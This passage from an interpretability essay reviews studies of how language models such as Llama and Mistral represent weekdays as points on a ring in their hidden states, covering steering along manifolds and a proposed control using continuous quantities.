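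Gupta and colleagues examined the two groups of states separately because averaging them together would be misleading. If half the states lay at Monday and half at Wednesday, their average would lie in Tuesday's direction, at 62 per cent of the radius, even though no state was there.

The typical angle between a state and the nearest spoke stayed about the same, at 0.19 days for a clear preference and 0.22 for an even balance. If these figures refer to the nearest of all seven spokes, they are weak evidence for separate points, because states spread evenly around the ring would average 0.25. Better evidence is that states for days two or three apart form two groups at the named days and do not fill the arc between them.

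For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close together to separate cleanly. This leaves the most relevant case unresolved, because only for neighbouring days does no other day lie on the arc between them. A state between Monday and Wednesday could be read as Tuesday, so that position is poorly suited to representing uncertainty between the two.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that uncertainty has a separate dimension. In layer 70 of Llama 3.1 70B, they grouped the weekday questions by offset, from 1–5 up to 16–20. Larger offsets made the model less certain. Each group formed its own circle, and together the circles formed a shape like a curved cylinder. Steering around the first three circles kept the days in order, and the outputs became more uncertain with each successive group.

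These circles are made of averages, so they do not show where individual answer states lie. The prompts from Gupta and colleagues also express uncertainty in their wording, which is different from a model splitting probability between answers. When Mistral splits its probability between Thursday and Friday on an arithmetic question, its state at the last token might well lie between the points for those days. Plotting individual answer states against the probabilities of the two days would test this directly.

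### Days in ordinary text

Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything else on the arcs between the days. They took 49,678 excerpts from a large collection of web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They used a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and plotted Llama's layer-28 states for the rest.

The gaps between days seemed full at first. States for the same day lay a root-mean-square distance of 0.65 ring radii from their average, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. The preceding text could cause this scatter either by pushing all seven days in the same direction or by turning the ring, which would move each day towards a neighbour.

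To separate the two, Gupta and colleagues replaced the final day in every excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven resulting states. This removes a push that all seven days share but keeps a rotation, because a rotation moves opposite days in opposite directions and leaves their average unchanged. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the states formed seven distinct clusters. The shared push accounted for about 87 per cent of the original scatter, measured by squared distance. The halfway point between two neighbouring days is 0.45 radii from each, or nearly three standard deviations if the remaining scatter is equal in all directions.

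Context therefore shifts the whole ring far more than it rotates it. But later layers do not receive the other six versions of a sentence, so they cannot subtract the average across versions. Some states in the raw plane lie between days, and the model must either work despite the shift or correct for it using information from other directions. Gupta and colleagues did not test which happens.

### The ring's defenders and a missing control

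The two sides largely agree about what the layer-28 states look like. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a May 2026 essay on the work of Wurgaft and colleagues, describes "seven clusters in a circle" and presents the curve as a way to model them. It mainly claims that steering along the curve gives better control than steering along a straight line, which can be true even if no states lie on the arcs between the clusters.

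Wurgaft and colleagues go further and argue that steering along the curve works because it stays where natural states are common, while a straight line leaves that region. If the weekdays formed seven separate clusters, the curve would also cross gaps with few natural states. Their paper appeared five months before the one by Gupta and colleagues and did not test early layers. Gupta and colleagues thank Joshua Engels, Eric Michaud and Thomas Fel for comments on their draft, and Fel is a senior author of the steering paper.

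Weekdays may also be an unusually favourable case for separate points because the concept has only seven values, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a quantity that varies continuously. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers drawn from bell curves with different averages. The model's hidden states formed a smooth curve as the average rose from 300 to 700. Sarfati and colleagues could estimate the probe direction for 350 by interpolating between the directions for 300 and 400, then compare it with a probe trained on that value. They note that probes for unrelated categories, such as cats, dogs and horses, would not behave this way.

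The sensitivity test needs a control of this kind. Gupta and colleagues note that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural states, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. Researchers could fit a spline to the averages for 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700 and steer along it from an early layer. If sensitivity stayed low at 350, where natural states exist, the peaks between weekdays would be good evidence of empty gaps. If it rose there too, those peaks would reflect the spline and the later layers more than the weekdays.
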